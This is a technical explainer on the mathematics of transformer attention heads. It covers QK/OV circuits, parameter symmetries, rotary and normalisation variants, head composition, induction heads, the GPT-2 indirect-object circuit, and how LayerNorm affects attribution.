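$$T(t) = \Big(\text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\Big)\, t$$

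where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix. The first term involves no movement between positions, so it can only predict the next token from the current one. For example, it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

Each head adds a term with two tables. $W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E$ gives the attention score for every pair of tokens, and $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ gives the effect of every attended token on every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has around 2.5 billion entries.

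Together, the tables describe *skip-trigrams*, patterns of the form "A … B C". When the current token is B, the head attends to an earlier A and changes the logit of C as the next token. For example, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" raise the logit of "nes", which continues "Knesset", Israel's parliament. Other skip-trigrams handle quirks of tokenization. The name " Ralph" with a leading space may be one token, while "Ralph" after an opening quotation mark splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

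Elhage and colleagues compare this understanding to that of a giant linear regression. The algorithm is no longer mysterious, but it has far too many numbers to keep in mind. Individual entries can also be misleading. A head may have a zero where we expect a large number because another head already does that work, and scores for different current tokens aren't directly comparable.

A few heads in these models respond mainly to position, not token identity. One attends to either the current token or the previous one. The formula for the score table leaves out position, so it doesn't describe these heads well.

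### Errors that factoring forces

A skip-trigram involves three tokens, but a head stores it in two tables that each cover only two of them. Elhage and colleagues compare this to writing a function of three variables as $f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b)\, f_2(a, c)$, where $a$ is the source token, $b$ the current token and $c$ the next one. The current token can therefore only scale the source token's effect on the next token by one overall weight.

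Suppose a head has to help predict the last word of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Say it attends to "keep" with weight 0.5 from "in" and 0.4 from "at". With full attention on "keep", its OV circuit would add 4 to the logit of "mind" and 6 to that of "bay".

| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "keep … in" | 2 | 3 |
| "keep … at" | 1.6 | 2.4 |

All four entries are positive, including those for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". No choice of positive numbers avoids this, because the second row is always a multiple of the first. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in their models. They think the tradeoff is probably worthwhile for the model, but they left open how much the errors hurt its predictions and how far they persist in larger models.

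Other parts of the model can mask the error. For example, the direct path from "in" can make "mind" more likely than "bay", but it does this whether or not "keep" came earlier. Two heads could handle the two phrases correctly, but a model with 12 heads has too few to do this for every such case.

### Do the heads copy?

Many of the largest entries in the tables of one-layer models describe copying, where attending to a token raises the logit of the same token. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to look for copying without reading billions of numbers. An *eigenvector* of a matrix $M$ is a vector $v$ that $M$ only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, and $\lambda$ is its *eigenvalue*. For the full OV table $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. The combination might contrast singular with plural words,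 so that each group raises its own logits and lowers the other's.

A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, which Elhage and colleagues took as a sign of significant copying. The calculation takes little compute because $AB$ and $BA$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, which reduces a 50,000-by-50,000 problem to a 64-by-64 one.

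They doubted that the test captures copying exactly. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV table

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ -2 & 4 \end{bmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, with eigenvectors (3, 2) and (1, 1), so it passes the test. But the first entry in its first column is −1, so attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. This can happen because the two eigenvectors are far from perpendicular. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, here −1 + 4 = 3, so positive eigenvalues imply copying on average but not for every token.

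The test may also define copying too broadly or too narrowly. In slightly larger models, some heads copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words rather than individual tokens, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. Elhage and colleagues also found that the heads mostly copy when they read the tables by hand and when they used other measures, such as the diagonal entries and how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. The finding of widespread copying therefore doesn't depend on the eigenvalues alone.

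Researchers still use the eigenvalue test. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) applied it to a one-layer model with two heads and identified one as a copying head. The test covers only the OV circuit, which describes what a head does once it attends to a token, so the result doesn't show when the head would copy.

### Which matrices can we pin down?

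The model's output depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through their product, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. Take any invertible matrix $S$ with as many rows and columns as the head's width. Replace $W_Q$ with $S W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $S^{-\top} W_K$, where $S^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $S$. Then

$$(S W_Q)^{\top} (S^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^{\top} S^{\top} S^{-\top} W_K = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

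All the attention scores stay the same. The value side has the same freedom, since $(W_O S^{-1})(S W_V) = W_O W_V$.

This change doesn't preserve the angles between keys. Suppose a head of width two has the query (2, 3) and the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. The scores are 2 and 3. We can choose $S$ so that the keys become (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the query becomes (2, 1). The scores are still 2 and 3, but the angle between the keys is now 45 degrees. So if two tokens have similar keys, the similarity may come from an arbitrary choice of coordinates inside the head.

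Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts the degrees of freedom in this ambiguity. For a head of width $D$ in a stream of width $E$, the two query-key matrices have $2DE$ entries, and the choice of $S$ leaves $D^2$ degrees of freedom that no output can determine. For $D = 128$ and $E = 4{,}096$, that is 16,384 out of about a million, or 1.6%. This small fraction is still enough to change every angle and length in the head's internal space.

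Morrow also tested the symmetry while training a small model on Shakespeare's text. Every 200 steps, he replaced each head's $W_Q$ and $W_K$ with a more balanced pair that had the same product. This made no difference to the overall loss.

Some published methods nonetheless rely on these angles. KeyDiff, for example, saves memory on long texts by comparing stored keys by cosine similarity and discarding some of them. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), who discuss KeyDiff in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, don't dispute that it works. But two versions of a model with identical outputs could have different cosines, and KeyDiff could then discard the keys of different tokens, so the cosines can't explain what the model computes.

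They suggest measuring how much attention scores would change if one key replaced another:

$$d(k_1, k_2)^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(q \cdot (k_1 - k_2))^2\big]$$

where the average runs over the queries that actually occur. In the example, with its single query, this distance is 1 both before and after the change of coordinates.

Yao and colleagues accept that the angles are real facts about the trained model, since training produces one particular $W_Q$ and $W_K$. But they point out that these facts describe one set of weights, not the function the model computes. To claim more, a researcher would have to show that the angles are stable across training runs.

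The ambiguity doesn't change $W_{QK}$, $W_{OV}$, or the subspaces of the stream that the head reads from and writes to. It also doesn't affect the *singular value decomposition* of $W_{QK}$ that Franco and colleagues use, since this depends only on $W_{QK}$. The decomposition rewrites the score as a sum of terms, each of which multiplies the query position's component along one direction of the stream by the source position's component along another.

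### Rotary position encoding

The toy models of 2021 added information about position to the stream vectors just before calculating queries and keys. Many current models use *rotary position encoding* (RoPE), which splits the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Only the difference between the two rotations affects the dot product, so the score is

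$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} R(j - i)\, W_K\, x_j$$

where $R(j-i)$ is the rotation for that distance. In place of one QK matrix, the head has a family of them, one for each distance.

For a head of width two, suppose the rotation is a quarter turn per token, and the query and key are both (1, 0) before rotation. The score is 1 if the two tokens are at the same position, 0 if they are one token apart, and −1 if they are two tokens apart, although the stream vectors are the same each time. A head of width 128 has 64 pairs of coordinates, which rotate at different speeds.

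Heads vary in how much this family of matrices differs from a single matrix. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) splits the family into the fixed matrix $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ and a remainder that depends on distance, then averages the squared size of the remainder, relative to that of the fixed matrix, over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, this ratio was lowest in heads that behave like induction heads, with rank correlations from −0.55 to −0.74. The ratio measures only how strongly a head's weights allow position to affect its scores, so a head with a high ratio may still ignore position on a given input.

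Franco and colleagues recover a single QK matrix by rotating the stream vectors instead. They prove that, under mild conditions, we can transform the vectors at the two positions so that the original $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ gives the right score. This makes the matrix easier to analyse, but the transformed vectors then depend on position.

With RoPE, the attention pattern depends on the distance between tokens, but $W_{OV}$ is still one fixed matrix, as *RoVE* (2026) notes. RoPE also limits how $W_Q$ and $W_K can change without altering the attention scores, because the scores must now stay the same at every distance. Morrow finds that the undetermined degrees of freedom drop from $D^2$ to $D$, or from 16,384 to 128 for a head of width 128. Each pair of entries can still be rotated and rescaled. Because each pair can have its own scale, the angles between keys still aren't fixed, as Yao and colleagues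 show. The value and output matrices can still be changed as freely as without RoPE, according to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026).

### Grouped-query attention

While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes a lot of memory. *Grouped-query attention* reduces the memory needed by letting several query heads use the same keys and values. Llama-2-70B has 64 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so 8 heads share each set.

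The factoring still works. For head $h$ in group $g$, the two matrices are

$$W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^{\top} W_K^g, \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_O^h\, W_V^g$$

The heads in a group all read the source token through the same $W_V^g$. Each head has its own queries and output matrix, so it can still attend to different positions and write in different directions from the others. Eight separate heads of width 128 could extract up to 1,024 different numbers from a token, but a group of eight can extract only 128.

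Sharing also makes the heads use the same coordinates, so if we transform the shared keys with a matrix, we have to transform the queries of all eight heads to match. Without RoPE, this cuts the number of undetermined query-key parameters in a layer of Llama-2-70B from 1,048,576 to 131,072, by Morrow's count. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on the weights, two sets of parameters compute the same function only if they are related by one invertible matrix for the keys and one for the values of each group.

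### Query-key normalisation

Query and key vectors can grow so long during training that the softmax puts nearly all its weight on one token, which makes training unstable. *Query-key normalisation* prevents this by dividing each query and key by its root mean square, which is proportional to its length, and multiplying each entry by a learned gain. OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 use it, according to *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026).

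If the model normalises before it rotates, and $\Gamma_Q$ and $\Gamma_K$ are diagonal matrices that hold the gains, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top}\, \Gamma_Q\, R(j-i)\, \Gamma_K\, W_K\, x_j}{\text{rms}(q_i)\;\text{rms}(k_j)}$$

The numerator still contains a fixed matrix for each distance, but the denominator depends on the input. Dividing by the query's size changes a whole row of scores by the same factor, which makes the attention pattern sharper or flatter without changing how the tokens rank. The key's size differs from token to token, so dividing by it can change the ranking. For the query (1, 0), the keys (3, 4) and (2, 0) have scores of 3 and 2. Dividing each key by its length changes the scores to 0.6 and 1, so the second token now has the higher score.

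Tao and colleagues tested whether models use the lengths of their keys. In models with 190 million parameters, they swapped key lengths between different texts at the same position and kept the directions. The loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention but by only 0.00012 with query-key normalisation, so the standard model was using lengths that normalisation removes. This is consistent with the freedom to change coordinates because, although a key's length depends on the coordinates, doubling the key doubles its scores in any of them.

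Normalisation also removes much of that freedom. If we stretch one coordinate of the keys and shrink the same coordinate of the queries by the same factor, their dot products stay the same but the sizes in the denominator change. So the argument that angles between keys are arbitrary doesn't carry over directly to models with query-key normalisation.

Whether heads are still independent depends on how the normalisation is done. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes the common implementation as calculating a separate scale for every token and head. But *SwiftQK* (2026) reports that several recent series of open models calculate one scale across the queries of all heads in a layer, and another across all the keys. In those models, a large query in one head scales down the scores in every other head of the layer, so we can't calculate one head's attention pattern from its own matrices alone, although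 we can still sum the heads' outputs.

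## How do attention heads combine into algorithms?

In a one-layer model, no head can use another head's output. Adding a second attention layer lets its heads read what first-layer heads wrote to the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues call *composition*. Without composition, a two-layer attention-only model would be equivalent to a one-layer model with more heads.

### Three kinds of composition

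A head computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream, so an earlier head can influence it in three ways. In *query composition* (Q-composition), the earlier head's output changes the later head's queries. In *key composition* (K-composition), it changes the keys that those queries are matched against. Both alter the later head's attention pattern. In *value composition* (V-composition), the earlier head's output becomes part of the information the later head moves, and the attention pattern stays the same.

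With superscripts 1 and 2 for the earlier and the later head, the virtual weights for the three kinds are

$$\text{Q: } (W_{QK}^{2})^{\top} W_{OV}^{1}, \qquad \text{K: } W_{QK}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1}, \qquad \text{V: } W_{OV}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1}$$

To compare pairs of heads, Elhage and colleagues measure the size of each product with the *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They divide it by the norms of the two factors, so that heads with large weights don't automatically score highly. For key composition, the ratio is

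$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{2} \rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^{1} \rVert_F}$$

and the other two follow the same recipe. The ratio lies between 0 and 1.

Take a stream with two entries. The earlier head copies the first entry of the attended vector into the second entry at its own position. The later head scores a pair of positions by multiplying the first entry at the query position by the second entry at the key position. Then

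$$W_{OV}^{1} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK}^{2} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The product for key composition has a single 1 in the top left corner, so its ratio is 1. The product for query composition is all zeros. The later head's keys depend entirely on the entry the earlier head writes to, and its queries don't depend on it.

The ratio is rarely exactly zero, even for unrelated heads. For two matrices with random orientations in a 768-dimensional stream, it is about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtract the average ratio for random matrices of the same shape.

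### Multiplying out two layers

A two-layer attention-only model embeds the tokens, applies two attention layers and unembeds the result. With normalisation left out, this is a product of four factors:

$$T = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_{h_2} A^{h_2} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_2}\Big)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_{h_1} A^{h_1} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_1}\Big)(\text{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

*Path expansion* multiplies out the brackets, which turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per route from input to output:

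$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_{h} A^{h} \otimes W_U W_{OV}^{h} W_E + \sum_{h_2,\, h_1} A^{h_2} A^{h_1} \otimes W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E$$

With 12 heads per layer, the sum has 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms. The first is the direct path, as in a one-layer model. The next 24 each describe one head, from either layer, acting alone on the token embeddings. They look like the skip-trigram terms of a one-layer model, but a second-layer head can have a much more complex attention pattern.

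The last 144 terms come from value composition. Elhage and colleagues call them *virtual attention heads*, because each has its own attention pattern, $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, and its own OV matrix, $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. If the second head attends from position 9 to position 6 with weight 0.5, and the first attends from 6 to 2 with weight 0.8, the virtual head carries information from 2 to 9 along that route with weight 0.4. Two heads that each attend to the previous token combine into one that reaches two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw previous-token heads but none that attend two tokens back, possibly because virtual heads already move that information. Virtual heads could also suit small tasks, such as tracking the tense of a text, that do not need all 64 dimensions of an ordinary head.

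The expansion of the logits takes the attention patterns as given. To see how a second-layer pattern arises, we have to expand the scores too. Let $e_i$ be the token embedding at position $i$, and let $\tilde{e}_i$ be what one particular first-layer head adds there. If we ignore the other first-layer heads, a second-layer head's score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = (e_i + \tilde{e}_i)^{\top} W_{QK}\, (e_j + \tilde{e}_j) = e_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, \tilde{e}_j + \tilde{e}_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, e_j + \tilde{e}_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, \tilde{e}_j$$

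A one-layer model has only the first of these terms, which compares the two tokens. The second is key composition, the third is query composition, and the fourth uses both at once.

### An induction head, step by step

If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, "B" is a good guess for the next token. An *induction head* makes this prediction by finding an earlier copy of the current token and copying the token that came after it. It does this for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

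The head has to attend to B because of the token before it, but B's embedding contains no information about its neighbours. An earlier head solves this problem by writing each token's identity into the stream at the following position.

In a numerical example, the text is "A B C A" after a start token, and the stream has two sections, one for a position's own token and one for the token before it. A first-layer head attends to the previous position and copies that token into the previous-token section. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query from the own-token section at the final "A" and its keys from the previous-token section. A match scores 5.

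| Position | Own token | Written by the first head | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start | 0 | 0.007 |
| 1 | A | start | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The head's OV circuit reads the own-token section at the attended position and raises the logit of the same token. Since almost all the attention is on position 2, the model predicts "B". When there is no earlier match, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found attend to the start token and do nothing.

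All of the matching happens in the key-composition term. A previous-token head with full attention on position $j-1$ writes $\tilde{e}_j = W_{OV}^{1}\, e_{j-1}$, so the term becomes

$$e_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1}\, e_{j-1}$$

The score at position $j$ depends on the token at $j-1$. If the matrix in the middle gives high scores to pairs of identical tokens, the head attends to positions that follow a copy of the current token. Elhage and colleagues write the same term as $\text{Id} \otimes A^{h_{-1}} \otimes W$. Here $\text{Id}$ leaves the query side in place, $A^{h_{-1}}$ shifts the key side by one position, and $W$ compares the tokens.

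Query composition could in principle do the same job. An earlier head would copy the position of the first "A", and the later head would then attend to the position after it. This works only if the residual stream contains positional information that a head can copy. The explainer *Induction heads* points out that the stream is not given this information in models that add it only when computing queries and keys. The explainer adds that transformers seem able to derive positions on their own, but it reports no known evidence that they build induction heads this way.

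### How strong was the original evidence?

Elhage and colleagues first tested what the heads do by giving the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so it could not rely on which words usually follow which. The induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token. This is good evidence for the behaviour, but other mechanisms could produce the same attention pattern.

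Elhage and colleagues then tested the mechanism using the weights. If the explanation is right, the key-composition term should match identical tokens and the OV circuit should copy, so both matrices should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All of the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both. The researchers had picked these heads partly for their large key composition, but that selection doesn't explain the result, because a matrix can be large without having positive eigenvalues. However, positive eigenvalues show copying only on average.

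To check whether virtual attention heads could be ignored, they needed to delete terms that exist only in the expanded formula. They did this by running the model several times on the same text:

1. Run it normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output but add zeros to the stream in its place. The loss is that of the direct path alone.
3. Run it again, adding the outputs saved in the previous run and saving the new ones. The saved outputs came from heads that saw only the embeddings, so the loss now includes single heads but no virtual ones.
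4. Repeat. Each run allows paths through one more head.

The difference in loss between successive runs is the contribution of paths of a given length. Virtual attention heads made little difference in this model, even taken together. Among the single heads, those in the second layer seemed most worth studying. The saved patterns already include the effects of query and key composition, so the experiment doesn't measure how important those effects are.

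### A mistake in the composition diagram

The original paper included a diagram of the composition ratios between all pairs of heads. It showed significant key composition with a single first-layer head and no other significant composition. The diagram was wrong. To save computation, the authors' software reordered the matrices in each product, which is allowed when calculating eigenvalues but not when calculating Frobenius norms. For example, let

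$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad N = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Both $MN$ and $NM$ have only zero eigenvalues, but the first has norm 0 and the second has norm 1.

The faulty calculation roughly measured how much an induction head's query used the subspace that the previous-token head had written to. Because this property is distinctive of induction, the diagram showed induction but missed other composition. In the corrected version, key composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The model had more composition than the paper's main text describes. The explanation of induction still holds, but the minimal two-head circuit is too simple for some of the heads.

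Even when the ratio is calculated correctly, a few directions with large weights can dominate it, as Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) point out in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. Their score measures only how much the subspace one head writes to overlaps with the subspace another reads from. If each subspace consists of 64 axes of the same coordinate system, the score is the number of axes they share.

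The measures gave different results on a two-layer attention-only model with two previous-token heads. The overlap between a first-layer head's output and a second-layer head's keys was large only for the two pairs that combined a previous-token head with the strongest induction head. The Frobenius ratio was large for just one of these two pairs, and it was also relatively high for many unrelated pairs.

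### A circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, with MLP layers in between. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the *indirect object*, so they called the task indirect object identification. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes, mainly by intervening on the heads' activations.

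In outline, the algorithm finds the name that occurs twice and outputs the other one. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" is repeated. *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) pass this information to the final position, where it changes the queries of *name-mover heads*, an example of query composition. The name movers then attend less to "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

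Wang and colleagues evaluated the circuit for faithfulness (whether it performs like the full model), completeness (whether it includes all the parts the model uses) and minimality (whether it leaves out unnecessary ones). The results supported their explanation but showed gaps in it. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 framework, noted in 2023 that the analysis covers only a narrow range of text. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task at 79.7%.

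Some of the circuit is visible in the weights without running any prompts. Yamagiwa and colleagues scored all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small. One of the 20 largest overlaps between outputs and queries was from an S-inhibition head to a name mover. They also tested how well each measure picks out the 36 heads they had labelled for the task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, overlap averaged 0.395 and the Frobenius ratio 0.265, so both are far from reliable. Overlap missed the links from duplicate-token heads and induction heads to the keys of an S-inhibition head. The comparison also treats one task's circuit as the standard, so a measure could score badly while still detecting composition that matters in other tasks.

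### Do large models still use induction?

*In-context learning* is a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to improve its predictions without changing its weights. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of every size. Part of their evidence was that induction heads form early in training, during a short phase in which in-context learning also improves sharply. They described their evidence for large models as preliminary and indirect.

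A head that matches exact tokens can't explain tasks such as translation, where the same word may have two tokens in one language and five in another. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words or meanings. They studied Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

They built prompts in which random tokens came before a name or phrase of several tokens, and the sequence then began to repeat. They also made corrupted versions with a different first half, which removed the information needed to copy. They transferred one head's output at a time from the original into the corrupted version, at the position just before the phrase, and measured the effect on the phrase's second token. A head that raises the probability of a token two steps ahead may be carrying the whole phrase. To find token-level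 heads, they used random tokens throughout and measured the effect on the next token.

The two rankings had little overlap. Token-level heads tended to attend to the next token to be copied, and concept-level heads to the last token of the next word. In Llama-2-7b, the correlation between a head's effect and the corresponding attention score was 0.63 for token copying and 0.44 for concept copying. Some heads did both kinds of copying.

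Feucht and colleagues then disabled the top heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages. Without the concept-level heads, Llama-2-7b got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Without the token-level heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. It could copy lists of English words in either case, which suggests the two mechanisms work in parallel. Results were similar in the other models, except that disabling token-level heads had a less clear effect in Pythia-6.9b.

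With 32 token-level heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The number 32 was chosen because it produced this effect without stopping copying altogether.

The concept-level heads seem to carry meanings that don't depend on language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 such heads while Llama-2-7b translated a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to output the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese. When they instead inserted the outputs of *function vector heads*, which carry information about which task to perform, the model translated the Japanese prompt's word into the wrong language.

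This weakens the 2022 proposal in its literal form. Feucht and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Yin and Steinhardt, who argue that function vector heads, rather than token-level induction heads, are mainly responsible for learning a task from a few examples. But the 2022 proposal allowed for approximate matching, so how much of it still holds depends partly on how broadly we define induction.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examines approximate matching in Claude Haiku 3.5. Early induction heads often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. One middle-layer head matches rhymes. At the end of a line that finishes with "gleam", it attends to the line break after an earlier "dream" and predicts another line break. The paper splits the head's attention score into contributions from pairs of learned features. The pair that contributed most matched the "ea"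 sound in the current word with a line break that follows an "ee" sound. The OV circuit copied the line break as in literal induction, so only the QK circuit differs.

They also traced a case of key composition that attention patterns alone would not have shown. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an apparently irrelevant "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written Zambia-related features at the "a" position. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they substituted each of 51 other African countries, the median attention was 0.27. This fits their explanation that the head attends between places that don't belong together. They think they understand only part of what the head does.

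A name such as "induction head" or "name mover" may also describe only part of what a head does. Luger and colleagues found one head that helps measure the width of a line, links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and connects the fragments of long words. A circuit found on one of these tasks wouldn't reveal the head's other two functions.

### Why not expand everything?

In an attention-only model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, each path to the logits either skips a layer or goes through one of its heads. The number of terms is therefore

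$$(1 + H)^L$$

For two layers of 12 heads, this gives the 169 terms above. A model with as many layers and heads as GPT-2 small, but no MLP layers, would have $13^{12}$ terms, or about 23 trillion. Of these, 9,504 are paths through exactly two heads, and 380,160 are paths through exactly three.

Attention scores are harder to expand because the residual stream enters them twice, through the query and the key. A head in the twelfth layer has $13^{11}$ terms on each side, which makes about $3 \times 10^{24}$ products. Many of these terms contain an earlier head's attention pattern, which is a softmax over scores that have their own expansion. Freezing the patterns, or treating them as constants, avoids these nested expansions, but the result holds for only one input at a time.

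A long list of terms is manageable if a few of them account for nearly all of the effect, as in the two-layer model. We can't assume this for deeper models, where Elhage and colleagues expected virtual attention heads to matter more. Terms that are negligible individually may also matter together. The method of repeated runs needs only one more run for each additional path length, but it measures the combined effect of all paths of that length and doesn't identify the important ones. Attribution graphs, a later method, trace only the strongest influences on the model's output for a particular prompt. Real models also have MLP layers, whose non-linear step prevents us from multiplying out the paths that go through them.

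## Where does the additive picture of the residual stream need correction?

The unrolled sum is exact, but most of the formulas built on it so far describe an idealised transformer with no normalisation, usually no MLP layers, and a single stream in which no coordinate is special. Real models differ on each of these points, which affects how we should interpret attributions, ablations and virtual weights.

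### Normalisation

In most current models, each layer normalises the vector it reads from the stream, and the model normalises once more before the unembedding. This *pre-norm* design leaves the stream itself unchanged, so its terms still add up, but layers no longer read it linearly. The two common methods are LayerNorm and RMSNorm. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries,

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2}$$

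$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\text{rms}(x)} \odot \gamma, \qquad \text{rms}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned gains and biases.

Most of this folds into the neighbouring weights. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map $P$, which removes the component of $x$ along (1, 1, …, 1), and the gains form a diagonal matrix $\Gamma$. A layer that reads with $W_{\text{in}}$ therefore gets

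$$W_{\text{in}}\,\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,(W_{\text{in}}\,\Gamma P)\,x + W_{\text{in}}\,\beta$$

We can calculate the matrix in brackets once and use it as the reading matrix, and the last term is a constant. Only the factor $1/\sigma(x)$ depends on the input. Elhage and colleagues (2021) treat it as a variable weight on all the paths through that normalisation. Paths through different layers then have different weights, which makes them hard to compare.

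The normalisation factor also lets one component shrink another's contribution. Suppose a stream has two entries and passes through RMSNorm without gains, and the first entry of the normalised vector is the logit of "fish" minus that of "help". The embedding is (0, 1) and head A writes (1, 0). Their sum, (1, 1), has a root mean square of 1, so head A contributes 1 to the logit difference. If an MLP layer then adds (0, 6), the stream becomes (1, 7), its root mean square rises to 5, and head A's contribution falls to 0.2. The odds of "fish" over "help" drop from 2.7 to 1.2, although the MLP layer wrote nothing in the direction that distinguishes the two words.

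The usual workaround is to record the scale from a normal run and treat it as a constant. With the scale frozen at 5, head A gets an attribution of 0.2 and the MLP layer gets 0, which correctly add up to the logit difference. But if we subtract the MLP layer's output and normalise again, the difference rises from 0.2 to 1, so the layer's direct effect is −0.8.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this discrepancy for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 sequences of text. On average, direct logit attribution differed from the direct effect by 49% of the effect's typical size (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%). This error comes from the final normalisation alone, because the measurement kept the outputs of all other components fixed.

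### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

One way to avoid the problem is to study a model without LayerNorm. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced $\sigma$ with a constant, its average over a few prompts. Replacing it everywhere at once broke GPT-2 small beyond recovery, but replacing it one normalisation at a time, with some further training after each step, worked. The procedure used about 500 million tokens and took two hours on one GPU.

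The resulting model had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, compared with 2.966 for a model with LayerNorm and equivalent fine-tuning. On the Pile, a broader collection of text, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimated that a gap of 0.05 corresponds to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters, and he didn't expect developers to accept that increase in loss in a production model.

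Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows how much each resulting model's loss exceeded that of the better control, either the original model or a fine-tuned model with LayerNorm.

| Model | OpenWebText | Filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | +0.067 | +0.086 |
| GPT-2 medium | +0.025 | +0.096 |
| GPT-2 large | +0.014 | +0.081 |
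| GPT-2 XL | +0.025 | +0.025 |

The filtered Pile leaves out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText. On the unfiltered version, the XL model without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. The medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01, so the difference comes from a few sequences on which the model without LayerNorm was extremely overconfident.

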